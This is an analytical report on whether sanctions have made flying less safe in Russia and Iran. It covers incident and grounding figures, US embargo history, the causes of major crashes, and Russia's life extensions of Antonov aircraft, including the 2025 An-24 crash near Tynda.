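The increase was also much larger for foreign-made aircraft. They had never accounted for more than 40 percent of incidents before, but their share rose to about 60 percent in 2023. Applying these percentages to the totals gives a rough comparison:

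| Incidents, January to August | 2018–2022 average | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made aircraft | At most 22 | About 72 | More than tripled |
| Russian and Soviet-built aircraft | At least 33 | About 48 | Rose by less than half |

If tired crews or careless managers had caused the whole increase, it should have been about the same in both groups. Lost support is therefore a likely cause of much of the difference. Other explanations are possible, because the leased aircraft also changed regulators in 2022, and journalists may have become more interested in faulty Boeings once sanctions made them news.

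The Superjet 100, a Russian regional airliner with Russian-French engines, still has its manufacturer's support but has lost that of its foreign engine partner. In 2024 Superjets had 56 incidents, the same number as Russia's Boeings, although airlines had almost twice as many Boeings. Losing support for one critical component may be enough to make an aircraft unreliable. The comparison would be stronger with figures for how often each type flew.

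Some headlines also use "engine failure" loosely. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia had 10 aircraft engine failures in one week* (2025) describes a serious case, in which a Superjet's engine failed as it climbed out of Antalya, but also a faulty thrust reverser, a device that helps an aircraft slow down, on a Superjet that had already landed in Tbilisi.

### Accidents and deaths

The fall from 46 accidents to 31 is only weak evidence about Boeings and Airbuses, because the committee counts all civil aviation in its region, including light aircraft and specialised work. *West Sanctions Russian Aviation, But Moscow Decides to Keep Planes Flying* (Harris, 2023) found that all but one of the 13 fatal crashes in Russia in 2022 involved aircraft weighing less than 5,700 kilograms.

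Deaths rose in 2025 mainly because of one crash. An Antonov An-24, a Soviet-built type that neither Boeing nor Airbus ever supported, crashed in July and killed all 48 people on board. Without that crash, the region would have had 29 deaths. Попов (2026), in *Количество авиакатастроф в 2025 году сократилось на 13%*, reports that worldwide, too, the accident rate fell that year, from 2.6 to 2.2 per million departures, while deaths rose from 296 to 387.

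JACDEC's figures are more useful for judging airliners, because they cover only civilian aircraft that weigh more than 5.7 tons or have at least 19 seats. The number of destroyed aircraft has stayed fairly steady, and serious incidents have risen only slightly. Deaths have averaged about 30 a year over the past decade, compared with 71 a year from 2000 to 2010. Richter thinks that a shortage of certified parts may explain some of the technical incidents, but "not to an extent where aircraft actually crash".

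In 2023, Harris, a historian of Russian aviation, similarly called the effect of sanctions on safety "ambiguous at best". He found that fatal crashes in Russia fell from 18 in 2021 to 13 in 2022, and deaths from 70 to 24. A 14 percent fall in traffic probably helped, but the region's accident rate per million departures also declined.

The region's record was already poor and erratic before the sanctions. Harris gives these rates of fatal crashes per million departures:

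| Year | Larger passenger aircraft in the committee's region | Scheduled American airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 2019 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 1.9 | 0 |

With swings that large, even a substantial increase in risk after 2022 could go unnoticed for several years.

Harris also has doubts about the committee. Its 2019 report is missing, and it declined to investigate the 2023 crash of a private jet belonging to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the mercenary leader who had mutinied two months earlier. He suspects political interference, but still considers its data the most systematic available. In its latest statement, the committee does criticize officials for failing to carry out its safety recommendations. Fatal airliner crashes are also much harder to hide than engine faults.

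Russian officials do not always want the figures to look good. In September 2025 they asked ICAO's members for relief from sanctions on aircraft parts and presented this as a safety issue. The transport watchdog, Rostransnadzor, has emphasised rising deaths to justify inspecting 51 regional airlines. According to prm.ua, it counted 17 accidents in 2024, up from eight in 2023. By October 2025 it had counted only four that year, but they had killed 53 people.

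The newest accident figures are more worrying. Vedomosti's *Число авиапроисшествий в СНГ в первом полугодии 2026 года выросло почти вдвое* (2026) reports that accidents in the post-Soviet region nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. If that continued all year, the region would have about 60 accidents, well above the 46 in 2024. Some increase was likely after an unusually good 2025, and light aircraft may account for most of the increase. Even so, the improvement in 2025 no longer looks like the start of a trend.

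### Why more faults need not mean more crashes

Airlines can deal with most faults before they become dangerous. A 747 pilot told The Insider that before one of a colleague's flights, the airline changed the aircraft four times because each one was unfit to fly. The passengers waited a long time but did not fly on a faulty aircraft.

In June 2026, Charter 97's *Russia's Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out* reported that the regulator, Rosaviatsia, had grounded three of Azur Air's nine aircraft after inspectors looked inside the engines with a small camera and found problems. The airline's aircraft had already made several unscheduled landings that year.

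A twin-engine airliner can land on one engine if the other fails. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in 100,000, and the two fail independently. Both will then fail on the same flight only once in ten billion flights. If bad maintenance makes each engine fail four times as often, a double failure will still occur only once in 625 million flights. This protection is much weaker if the failures share a cause, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both engines.

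Airlines have also given up some of their safety margin to keep aircraft flying. The engineer who spoke to The Insider said that Aeroflot had rewritten its list of acceptable defects, so that many faults that once grounded an aircraft no longer did. When brakes ran short, Aeroflot told pilots to use them sparingly and leave the runway at its far end, which increases the risk of running off the end when the runway is slippery. These accounts are anonymous and hard to check, but they describe dangers that a count of accidents would miss until they caused one.

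A Ural Airlines A320 came close to disaster in September 2023 when its hydraulics malfunctioned, apparently for reasons connected with sanctions, and it made an emergency landing. Harris cites a Russian aviation journalist who blamed the pilots more, because they had headed for another airport without enough fuel to reach it. Harris points out that most air disasters have several causes, so people who single out sanctions are often making a political argument. Ukrainian and exiled Russian media tend to stress the danger, while Russian officials and business media play it down.

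The war has also created risks that have little to do with Boeing or Airbus. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reports that drone alerts close airports and force aircraft to land at once or leave the area. False satellite-navigation signals, which can give an aircraft the wrong position, have led some crews to turn off collision warnings. In July 2025 a cyberattack wiped out most of Aeroflot's databases, including its records of where parts had come from. A conflict-zone warning from EASA (2025) covers western Russia until the end of January 2027. Flying in Russia would probably have become more dangerous even with full support from the makers.

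### The aircraft that stay on the ground

The clearest effect of losing support is that fewer aircraft can fly. If the normal 10 percent of their aircraft had been idle, the 11 largest airlines would have had about 67 on the ground in June 2026 instead of 130. S7, the largest private airline, accounts for more than a third of the difference. Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) reports that S7 had 33 of its 104 aircraft on the ground, mostly because of engine problems.

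S7's main trouble is a defect that the engine maker caused. Pratt & Whitney, which makes engines for many of the newer A320neo and A321neo jets, found a flaw in the metal of certain engine parts and called for early removals and inspections. Airlines elsewhere also had to park aircraft, but unlike S7, they could send their engines to the maker's repair network. The Moscow Times (2025) reported in January 2025 that S7 had grounded 31 of its 39 jets of these types. In June 2026 the number was 32, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Russian airlines operating with 19% of fleets grounded*. S7 has, however, returned two A320neos to service after long storage, according to ch-aviation's *Russia's S7 recovers two A320neo jets from lengthy storage*.

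Pobeda, Aeroflot's low-cost subsidiary, had all 42 of its Boeing 737s flying under the same sanctions. Belonging to a large state-controlled group probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Rossiya belongs to the same group and had 22 percent of its aircraft grounded. The type of aircraft probably matters too. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) found that airlines with more of the newer Western aircraft were struggling most. A new design may be harder to maintain without its maker's help than an old one, because mechanics know it less well and the maker is still finding its faults.

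Kommersant's count relies on Flightradar24 and other services, according to Lenta.ru's *Российские авиакомпании приземлили почти пятую часть парка* (2026), and flight-tracking data can't show why an aircraft is idle. Rosaviatsia's 2025 figures look much better, with 1,088 of 1,135 commercial aircraft (96 percent) airworthy. Both counts could be right if an aircraft can keep a valid certificate while it waits for an engine. As with Iran's F-14s, official fleet figures can include aircraft that rarely fly.

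The effect on passenger numbers has varied between airlines. Ural Airlines carried 7 percent fewer people in the first half of 2025 and blamed difficulty keeping its A320neos airworthy, www1.ru (2025) reports. Aeroflot Group carried 26 million passengers in the first half of 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, according to Interfax's *Aeroflot Group's passenger traffic down 4.3% amid flight restrictions in June* (2026). Parts still reach Russia through intermediaries, though the Insider engineer said they cost two to three times as much as usual, so a richer airline can keep more aircraft flying. Experts who spoke to Kommersant said having a third of the fleet grounded was "not a bad result" after more than four years of sanctions.

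### What Russia was planning in late 2026

Russia's aviation chief, Dmitry Yadrov, warned in October 2025 that airlines could lose 339 aircraft within five years in the worst case. Only 109 of those were foreign-made, so most of the losses would come from retiring Russian and Soviet-built aircraft. Russian factories could not replace them quickly. The BBC estimated that the factories had delivered only a small fraction of the airliners the government had planned, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia revealed to have built just 7 of the 108 passenger planes* (2024).

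The Superjet was supposed to help solve this problem, but it needs new engines. In September 2026, Aeroflot's chief executive, Sergei Alexandrovsky, said every airline flying Superjets would gradually lose some of them unless the state helped pay to replace their Russian-French engines with Russian ones (Meduza, *Aeroflot fears Superjet fleet will shrink without state help replacing engines*, 2026).

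Russia has also tried to rent Boeings or Airbuses that still have their makers' support. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as illegally re-registered Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reported on 7 October that Moscow had proposed a "wet lease", under which Vietnamese airlines would provide the aircraft, crews and maintenance. But the United States or Europe could penalise those airlines for taking part, and they depend on Boeing and Airbus too.

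## Do sanctions explain Iran's airline accident record?

Sanctions probably contributed to Iran's poor airline safety record, mainly by keeping its fleet old and cutting its airlines off from training and technical help. But none of the seven deadliest accidents clearly happened because sanctions had blocked a particular aircraft part. Crew errors and weak oversight explain more of these accidents.

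### What the United States banned and what it allowed

The United States began restricting trade with Iran after the seizure of its Tehran embassy in November 1979, and banned almost all of it in 1995. *Continuity of the United States Trade Embargo on the Civil Aviation* (2006), a paper by the Islamic Republic of Iran for an ICAO conference, describes the effect on Iranian airlines. American companies could not sell them aircraft, engines or spare parts. European airlines could not resell most American-made equipment to them, and foreign workshops could not fit American parts to their aircraft.

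The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Aircraft safety* (2025) made an exception to the sanctions, allowing the US government to license goods and services case by case to keep civil aviation and American-made airliners safe. Iran complained in 2006 that American officials considered parts only for American-made aircraft and had not honoured the exception in practice.

The United States eased its restrictions on Iranian aviation during the nuclear negotiations. In its *Statement of Licensing Policy* (2014), the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, favoured licensing safety work on Iranian airliners. The policy covered Iran Air but excluded other airlines on the sanctions list. After the 2015 nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, OFAC also favoured licensing sales of whole airliners, spare parts and maintenance, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *OFAC Authorizes Certain Commercial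 Passenger Aircraft Transactions with Iran* (2016). Iran could then order hundreds of new jets, but it had received very few when the United States left the deal in May 2018.

That October the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to let Iran import parts and services needed for civil aviation safety. The United States then withdrew from the treaty on which the case was based, according to Steptoe's *US Withdraws from Treaty of Amity with Iran*.

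The older case-by-case exception remained in force until 8 September 2026, when OFAC suspended it indefinitely in *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026). The Treasury imposed sanctions on 27 airlines the same day, so all Iranian airlines are now under sanctions, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2026). On 24 September the United Arab Emirates and Oman barred Iranian airlines, as Maccioni, Abouhassira and Azhari (2026) reported in *New US sanctions shut down Iranian flights*.

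### How dangerous is flying in Iran?

Bourse & Bazaar's *For Iranian Passengers, Old Planes and Few Parts Make Air Travel* compares air accident deaths per passenger journey in Iran and the rest of the world from 1997 to 2017. Iran had 1.89 deaths per million journeys, about 5.5 times the 0.34 in the rest of the world. It also had 41 accidents, 6 percent of the world total, on only 0.6 percent of the journeys, so its accident rate was ten times the global average. Both ratios can be right if the average accident in Iran killed about half as many people as the average accident elsewhere.

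A few very bad years account for much of the Iranian figure. People died in only nine of the 20 years, and 189 died in 2009, apparently 168 on a Caspian Airlines flight, 16 on an Aria Air flight and five on a training flight. Major crashes of Iranian civil aircraft in Iran killed roughly 490 people over the whole period, so 2009 accounts for almost two-fifths of the deaths. Without that year's deaths, Iran's rate would be about 1.2 per million journeys, or 3.4 times the rate elsewhere.

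The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of sanctions, because it is between Iran and the whole world. Much of the world's flying is in rich countries with newer aircraft and better-funded regulators. Iran is poorer and mountainous, and it used many Soviet-designed airliners. A fairer comparison would be with countries that have similar incomes, terrain and aircraft but no embargo.

Newer figures allow a rough version of that comparison. The Civil Aviation Authority of Iran's *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2024) records 14 accidents involving Iranian commercial aircraft from 2016 to 2023, and about 2.29 million aircraft movements in Iran. If a movement is one take-off or one landing, a domestic flight counts twice and an international flight once, so there were between 1.15 and 2.29 million flights. That gives Iran 6 to 12 accidents per million flights, well above ICAO's 2025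 world average of 2.2. But the range includes Africa's 2025 rate of 7.86, a figure from the airline association IATA reported by Connecting Travel.

These figures cover different years and use different counting rules, so they are only a rough guide. Still, most African airlines can legally buy parts from Boeing and Airbus, which suggests that a country can have an accident rate like Iran's without an embargo.

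Fatal accidents are too rare to settle the question. One of the plan's tables lists two fatal commercial accidents in Iran, with 242 deaths, and another lists three. The 242 deaths match the combined total of the 66 people killed in an Aseman Airlines crash in 2018 and the 176 killed when Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. If only the Aseman crash counts, Iran had one fatal accident in at most 2.29 million flights. IATA (2026) puts the recent world average at one per 5.6 million. But a country with average safety would have had a 20 to 35 percent chance of at least one fatal accident over that many flights.

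Totals for all Iranian aviation can mislead even more. The American Iranian Council's *Industry Spotlight* (2024) reports more than 2,000 deaths in plane crashes from 1979 to 2023. About half of these people probably died on military aircraft or on the two airliners shot down by missiles (the Ukrainian one and an Iran Air Airbus that the US Navy hit in 1988). The deadliest military crash killed 275 people on a Revolutionary Guard transport in 2003.

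### What caused the deadliest crashes?

The table lists the seven deadliest accidents since 1979 to airliners that Iranian airlines flew themselves. It leaves out the 1988 shootdown.

| Year | Aircraft and origin | Deaths | What went wrong | Likely role of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Boeing 727, American | 128 | Hit mountains in fog and snow while the landing aid and ground radar were out of order | Small: the revolution was less than a year old |
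| 1993 | Tupolev Tu-154, Soviet | 131 | Collided with an air force jet | None apparent |
| 1994 | Fokker F28, Dutch | 66 | Contaminated fuel stopped both engines | None apparent |
| 2002 | Tupolev Tu-154, Soviet | 118 | Hit a mountain on approach | Indirect at most |
| 2009 | Tupolev Tu-154, Soviet | 168 | An engine disc broke from metal fatigue | Indirect: choice of aircraft |
| 2011 | Boeing 727, American | 78 | Ice and the crew's handling of the engines made two of them stop | Indirect: age of aircraft |
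| 2018 | ATR 72, French-Italian | 66 | The crew descended too low in bad weather and stalled | Possible, through training |

Only the 2009 Caspian crash began with the failure of an aircraft part. An engine disc broke apart, and its fragments cut hydraulic lines and control rods, so the pilots could no longer steer. The plane was a Tu-154. American sanctions did not stop Russian companies from supporting that model, and this plane had been through technical checks in southern Russia the month before.

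Sanctions may still have contributed by limiting which aircraft Iran could buy. *Iran's regulators seen as factor in crashes*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Iranian officials said they relied on Russian aircraft because they could not buy new Boeings or Airbuses. It also reports complaints that Russian aircraft came with much weaker training, support and parts. Soviet-designed aircraft account for 417 of the 755 deaths in the table and American ones for 206, but this comparison is limited because it doesn't account for how often each type flew.

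The 2011 crash is similar. Boeing stopped making the 727 in 1984, and an airline that could buy aircraft freely would probably have replaced its 727s long before the crash. A newer aircraft might have coped better with the ice or the crew's mistakes.

Iranian investigators named the crew's actions as the main cause of the 2018 crash. The pilots should have diverted because the weather was below the airline's minimum for the airport, but they descended below the lowest safe altitude. They then met a mountain wave, a strong vertical air current that nobody had trained them to handle. Iran's parliament blamed the regulator and the airline, and also accused the manufacturer of withholding spare parts. The crash happened while the nuclear deal's exceptions were still in force, and the investigators' initial assessment found nothing wrong with the aircraft's structure.

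### The case against the embargo

The most detailed evidence against the embargo comes from a visit by independent experts in April 2005. Iran had complained to ICAO's assembly the year before, and ICAO sent the experts to examine how sanctions affected safety. Iran's 2006 paper quotes their findings.

The US government had refused to let Boeing modify the struts that attach the engines to the wings on five 747 freighters belonging to Saha Airlines. The experts expected Saha to fly them anyway. Only one of two channels worked on the approach radars at Tehran and Shiraz airports, because sanctions blocked the American replacement parts. Some manufacturers no longer sent service bulletins. Iran used Falcon 20 jets to calibrate airport landing systems, which 23 foreign airlines also relied on. The pilots of these jets could not use an American company's simulators abroad, so their training and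 checks stopped.

These are serious losses of support, and the refusal over the 747s shows that the safety exception did not always work. But the experts' attempt to link the embargo to a death is less convincing. On 20 April 2005, six days after the experts left Iran, the landing gear of a Saha Boeing 707 broke as it landed, and a child died. Worn parts can make landing gear fail, but so can a hard landing. Iran was also arguing for an end to the embargo, and it chose to quote passages about sanctions rather than its own failings.

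The effect of sanctions on the fleet is clearer. Iran International, an exile broadcaster, cites a report that about 60 percent of Iran's passenger aircraft were grounded and that the average age was around 28 years. The large Russian airlines, by comparison, had 19 percent of their aircraft idle in June 2026. The Israeli think tank INSS (2025) blames sanctions for Iran's difficulty in renewing its fleet, and says the country has smuggled in spare parts and whole aircraft.

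### The case against Iran's own management

Farzin Nadimi, who also studied Iran's F-14s, argues the opposite in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions*. He says Iran repeatedly hesitated to apply for safety licences, partly out of hostility to the United States. Instead, it bought second-hand aircraft and parts through front companies, and the officials and relatives who arranged these deals earned higher commissions. Iran also used civilian airlines to carry weapons and soldiers, which gave Washington a reason to punish the airlines.

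The argument about unused licences is only partly convincing. Boeing's request to modify the 747s failed, and the 2014 policy excluded several airlines. Nadimi himself says that banks still considered Iran too risky, which is partly why few of the jet sales after 2016 went through. Fear of sanctions was probably one reason for the banks' caution. Since September 2026 Iran has had no safety licences to apply for.

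His broader complaint about management has better support. An Iranian airline executive told the Los Angeles Times in 2009 that sanctions caused many safety problems, but he blamed most of the trouble on mismanagement by the aviation authorities. Regulators had withdrawn Aria Air's licence because its fleet was outdated, then let it start again under a slightly different name. In July 2009 one of its aircraft caught fire on the runway and 16 people died, including the managing director. The government also kept fares artificially low, which left airlines with less money for safety.

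ICAO's 2022 audit, whose scores appear in the National Aviation Safety Plan, found a similar weakness. Iran scored about 90 percent for its basic aviation laws, but 61 percent for qualified technical staff, 59 percent for surveillance and 49 percent for resolving safety problems. A ban on aircraft parts does not prevent inspectors from following up on faults, although sanctions may leave the government less money to hire staff.

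Nadimi's main example is the helicopter crash that killed President Ebrahim Raisi and seven others on 19 May 2024. Raisi was flying in a Bell 212, one of three helicopters that took off despite a forecast of bad weather. The American Iranian Council stresses that the helicopter was outdated and that production of the model had ended in 1998. But Iran had bought the Canadian-built helicopter in the 1990s with American approval, and Raisi could have travelled in the larger, better-equipped Russian one in the same convoy.

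Ten days after the crash, the military's investigators ruled out mechanical failure and sabotage. They had a political reason to blame sanctions, which makes their finding more believable. The search took 18 hours, and the helicopter seems to have lacked a working emergency locator, which Iran could have bought from many other countries. Mismanagement therefore explains the Raisi crash better than sanctions do, but one government helicopter flight is weak evidence about airlines.

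### Did the return of sanctions make flying more dangerous?

No Iranian passenger airliner seems to have had a fatal crash between the return of US sanctions in 2018 and the end of 2023. If shortages of parts were the main cause of fatal crashes, such crashes should have become more common. Even at the earlier rate of about one every two years, there would have been two or three. Luck and the drop in flying during the pandemic may explain the difference. Iranian airlines may also have grounded their least safe aircraft, as Russian airlines did.

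Iran's aviation chief went much further. In *Iran Aviation Survives 4 Years of Sanctions without Incident*, he claimed that the country had handled six million flights in nearly four years without an incident. His own agency's safety plan records fewer than three million aircraft movements in eight years, along with 111 serious incidents involving commercial aircraft.

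## What happened to Soviet-built aircraft when their design bureaus could no longer support them?

Russia kept flying many of its Antonov aircraft after falling out with the Ukrainian bureau that designed them, and Russian institutes took over extending their service lives. The deadliest recent crash of an Antonov in Russia, near Tynda in July 2025, happened because the crew misread their height. Investigators did not list the aircraft's age or the loss of its designer's support among the causes.

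### The Soviet division of labour

The Soviet Union kept aircraft design separate from production. A design bureau, such as Antonov, Ilyushin or Mikoyan (the MiG bureau), designed the aircraft, built the prototypes and kept the master drawings. Factories elsewhere built the production aircraft. After a set number of flight hours or years, each aircraft went to an overhaul plant, which took it apart, repaired it and sent it back into service. Central research institutes tested aircraft structures for all the bureaus.

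A Soviet design bureau remained responsible for an aircraft type as long as it flew. As the design authority, the bureau collected fault reports, issued corrections and advised on whether old aircraft could keep flying.

The Soviet break-up in 1991 left some design bureaus in different countries from the factories that built their aircraft. Ilyushin was in Moscow, but the factory that built its Il-76 freighter was in Uzbekistan. Antonov was in Kyiv, but a factory in Ulyanovsk, Russia, had built many of its giant An-124 freighters. The companies kept working together under contract until 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and war began in eastern Ukraine. Russia then had hundreds of aircraft whose designer was in a hostile country, and so did Ukraine, whose air force flew Russian-designed MiGs and Sukhois.

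### Antonov's slow break with Russia

The dispute was sharpest over the An-124, which the Russian cargo airline Volga-Dnepr flew around the world. Each side needed the other. According to AirInsight, the airframe and engines were Ukrainian but the flight deck and systems were Russian, and Antonov required an airworthiness check of each aircraft every 4,000 flight hours.

In 2016 Russian companies tried to move the designer's role to Ilyushin. Air Cargo News' *Antonov will move to ground Volga-Dnepr's An-124s only if support functions are* (2016) reports Antonov's reply that it alone had the full set of design and certification documents and had given its test materials to nobody. Antonov said that if Volga-Dnepr took its An-124s out of Antonov's supervision, it would tell international aviation bodies that it was no longer responsible for the aircraft's safety. Its president, Oleksandr Kotsiuba,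 told the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN that Russians could do as they liked at home, but that Antonov could have the aircraft banned from flying abroad. If anyone else handled the technical work, he said, "we are simply not able to guarantee the safety of flights".

Antonov had good technical reasons for this position, but also a commercial one. It ran a cargo airline with seven An-124s, while Volga-Dnepr had 12, and The Loadstar reports that the two companies were ending their joint sales business and becoming competitors.

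Carrying out the threat could also have harmed Antonov. Interfax's *Antonov enterprise ensures extended service life of foreign-operated An aircraft* quotes a November 2017 statement in which the company confirmed that it was still assessing Volga-Dnepr's An-124s and extending their service lives. Antonov said that international rules required a designer to support its civil aircraft. If it refused, it might lose its developer's licence, and the countries operating its aircraft might give its duties to someone else. Russian An-124 operators therefore still had some support from Antonov for several years after 2014.

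Russia was meanwhile developing a substitute for Antonov's support. Ilyushin was repairing and modernising An-124s and extending their service lives, according to its annual report for 2018, cited in Interfax's *Contract concluded to design super-heavy transport plane as An-124 Ruslan's replacement* (2019). When Ilyushin planned a heavily modified version, Antonov told Air Cargo News that it would be a new aircraft and should not carry the "An" name, and that Antonov would not be responsible for its safety.

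Some contact lasted until the full-scale invasion of 2022. According to the SSU, Ukraine's security service, Ilyushin sent an An-140, a small Antonov airliner, to Kyiv for technical work and testing before the invasion, and a Ukrainian court later confiscated it.

By August 2025 only three of Volga-Dnepr's 12 An-124 freighters still had valid airworthiness certificates, www1.ru (2025) reports. The loss of Antonov's support probably contributed, but so did Western sanctions, which took away much of the airline's work, leaving it with less money and less reason to keep the whole fleet airworthy.

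### How engineers extend an aircraft's life

A Soviet-designed aircraft has separate limits on flight hours, landings and calendar years, and it must stop flying when it reaches any one of them. The limits on hours and landings mainly guard against metal fatigue, the cracks that grow as the structure bends on every flight. The limit in years mainly guards against corrosion and ageing seals and wiring.

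To set a fatigue limit, engineers put a complete airframe in a rig and load it as thousands of flights would. If dangerous cracks appear after 120,000 simulated flights, they might divide by four to allow for variation between aircraft and approve 30,000 flights. To approve more, they need a longer test, evidence from dismantling old aircraft, or inspections frequent enough to catch a crack before it becomes dangerous. To plan those inspections, they must know where cracks will start and how fast they will grow. The original stress calculations and test results are the best guide to both, and Antonov says it never handed its materials over. Finding corrosion depends less on the designer, since a good overhaul plant can find most of it by opening up the aircraft.

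The Superjet still has its designer, and in October 2026 its permitted life rose from 15 to 20 years and from 25,000 to 40,000 flight hours (Сухоруков, *Срок службы самолетов SSJ 100 увеличен с 15 до 20 лет*). The evidence for the extension came from calculations, endurance tests on full-size structures and experience in service.

Russian regional airlines took the initiative on the Antonovs. Almost 100 An-24s and An-26s were still flying in Russia at an average age of about 50, and a quarter would be gone by 2030 without more investment, according to a Reuters report republished by Aviación al Día (2024). These small propeller aircraft can work in extreme cold, and Russia had no replacement ready.

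In March 2025 the State Research Institute of Civil Aviation (GosNII GA) signed a contract for work to extend the An-26's life, according to www1.ru's *An-26 aircraft service life to be extended to 60 years* (2025). The work should also raise the flying time allowed before the next overhaul from 20,000 to 26,000 hours, and the contractor has until January 2028 to finish. The institute ordered similar work on the smaller An-28 in September 2026, according to Интерфакс's *Срок службы самолетов Ан-28 планируется продлить с 40 до 50 лет* (2026). By comparison, the work to extend the life of the Yak-40, an old regional jet, involved its Russian designer, Yakovlev. A Yakovlev representative said in www1.ru's *Yak-40 aircraft service life planned to be extended to 60 years* (2025) that engineers would judge the aircraft against Russian standards for service life, strength and corrosion.

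| Aircraft | Limit before | Planned or new limit | Designer | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An-26 | 50 years | 60 years | Antonov, in Kyiv | Undisclosed contractor |
| An-28 | 40 years | 50 years | Antonov, in Kyiv | Undisclosed contractor |
| Yak-40 | 50 years | 60 years | Yakovlev, in Moscow | Yakovlev involved |
| Superjet 100 | 15 years | 20 years | Yakovlev, in Moscow | Tests and calculations complete |

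Russia thus plans the same ten extra years for the An-26 as for the Yak-40, although only the Yak-40 has its designer's help. The evidence that the An-26 can fly safely for that long may be weaker. The An-26 contract is worth a little over 7 million roubles, or roughly $80,000. A new full-scale fatigue test would cost far more, so the contractor will probably rely on old data, calculations and inspections. It may have more old data than Antonov's statement suggests, because Russia kept the central institutes that tested Soviet airframes.

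Another weakness is the lack of independence. GosNII GA is a subsidiary of the regulator, Rosaviatsia, according to Aviation Week's *Russia To Extend Service Life Of An-26 Turboprops*. The regulator's own institute therefore commissions the evidence for keeping the aircraft in service, at a time when the government badly needs them. Antonov had its own commercial motives, but it could refuse an extension without cutting off a Siberian town.

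### Ukraine faced the same problem in reverse

Ukraine had to replace the support that Russian design bureaus had provided for its military aircraft. In October 2014 its defence ministry issued rules for restoring missing technical documents, and in February 2015 it issued rules for extending service lives. In May 2016 Ukraine's military aviation regulator set out how to apply them.

Under this procedure, a military research institute plans the study. An overhaul plant with experience of the aircraft, or a company that makes similar equipment, does the practical work. The institute collects the results, arranges an expert review and drafts a decision giving the new limits and the extra maintenance they require. The head of the regulator then approves it. Ukraine can also move equipment to "operation by technical condition", which means keeping it in use beyond the maker's limits as long as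 it passes regular inspections.

Restoring missing drawings takes longer. The contractor establishes which aircraft type the surviving documents belong to and what is missing, then checks the documents against the real aircraft and corrects them. It then makes a trial batch of parts, which a commission compares with the restored drawings. Much of this is reverse engineering, which lets Ukraine copy a part's shape and material but doesn't necessarily reveal why the designer chose them.

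The Ukrainian procedure is public, including which body is responsible for each step, so outsiders can judge it more easily than an undisclosed Russian contract. However, the armed forces still approve their own aircraft. The procedure's results are hard to measure because the war has destroyed many of the aircraft and put much more strain on the rest.

### The crash near Tynda

On 24 July 2025, an Angara Airlines An-24 approaching Tynda, in Russia's Far East, struck trees on a hilltop about 15 km from the airport, killing all 42 passengers and six crew. The aircraft was built in 1976 and, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, had flown 58,014 hours over 38,529 flights, or about two flights a day for 49 years.

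Many people suspected that the aircraft was at fault. Oleksandr Laneckij, an aviation consultant who spoke to Benson that October, thought the crash had all the signs of a technical malfunction linked to sanctions. The aircraft had also lost cabin pressure at 4,300 metres in May 2017, on a ferry flight after life-extension work, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Antonov An-24RV RA-47315, Saturday 6 May 2017*. Charter97 (2025) counts four more incidents from 2018 onwards.

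But the Interstate Aviation Committee found no sign of a system failure before the impact. Fire had destroyed the flight-data tape, though the cockpit voice recording survived. The committee finished its investigation in January 2026 and blamed the crew for confusing two settings of the altimeter, which works out height from air pressure. The QFE setting shows height above the runway, and QNH shows height above sea level. Tynda's airport is about 600 metres above sea level and had switched to QNH. The crew set QNH but flew their assigned heights as if the altimeter showed height above the runway. At a reading of 900 metres, they would have been only about 300 metres above the runway.

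The committee listed several factors, according to AeroInside's translation. The crew were not prepared for airports that used QNH. The controller gave them the QNH pressure in millimetres of mercury without being asked, and they did not check that their settings matched their assigned heights. The airport's secondary radar was out of order, so the controller could not see how low the aircraft was. The crew had also switched off the spoken ground-proximity warning. A separate alarm sounded three seconds before the aircraft hit the trees.

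Criminal investigators reached much the same conclusion. Their experts found nothing wrong with the fuel and no significant effect from the weather, according to Российская газета's *В СК РФ рассказали о ходе расследования авиакатастрофы Ан-24 под Тындой* (2026). Кудряшова (2026) reports in *Суд прекратил дело командира Ан-24, разбившегося под Тындой* that the investigators accused the captain of failing to notice the co-pilot's mistake about the pressure. On 9 October 2026 the court announced that it had closed the case against the captain because he had died in the crash.

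Antonov could hardly have prevented this accident, because Russian aviation authorities choose the altimeter procedures and the airline trains its crews. The aircraft's age may have contributed indirectly, since a modern airliner would probably have had better terrain warnings, but the crew had silenced the warning on this one.

Angara's failings went beyond this flight. Inspectors found that its maintenance staff had recorded work they had not done and had not used the necessary tools, and the airline's representatives agreed with the findings. Rosaviatsia revoked its maintenance certificate within a week of the crash and later withdrew approval for its training centre (The Moscow Times, *Russia Grounds Siberian Airline Following Fatal Crash*, 2025). It then annulled the airline's operating certificate from 5 November 2025 (CAPA, *Angara Airlines*). In June 2026 a court ordered the company,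 by then renamed I8, to pay victims' relatives 7 million roubles (Ведомости, *Авиакомпания заплатит 7 млн рублей за крушение Ан-24 в Приамурье*, 2026).

These problems probably predate the break with Antonov. An Angara An-24 crashed in July 2011, killing seven people, when Russia and Ukraine were still on good terms. Another crashed in June 2019 after an engine failure, killing two. Izhavia, which operated the Tynda aircraft in 2017, has also lost its certificate. FlyMag's *Russia Grounds Izhavia After Regulator Revokes Airline’s Operating Certificate* attributes this to unresolved problems with maintenance, crew schedules and the workload of technical staff.

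### Old aircraft that still have a designer

Russia still has the designer of its Tu-22M3 bombers, Tupolev, in Moscow, so their problems give some idea of what age alone can do. One crashed in Irkutsk region on 15 June 2026, apparently after a malfunction. It was the third that Russia had lost to malfunctions in three years, according to Lapaiev's *Russian Aviation Industry Facing Problems*. The last Tu-22M3 left the factory in 1993. Nobody makes its engines any more, so a design bureau can explain how to repair a worn-out engine but cannot supply a new one.

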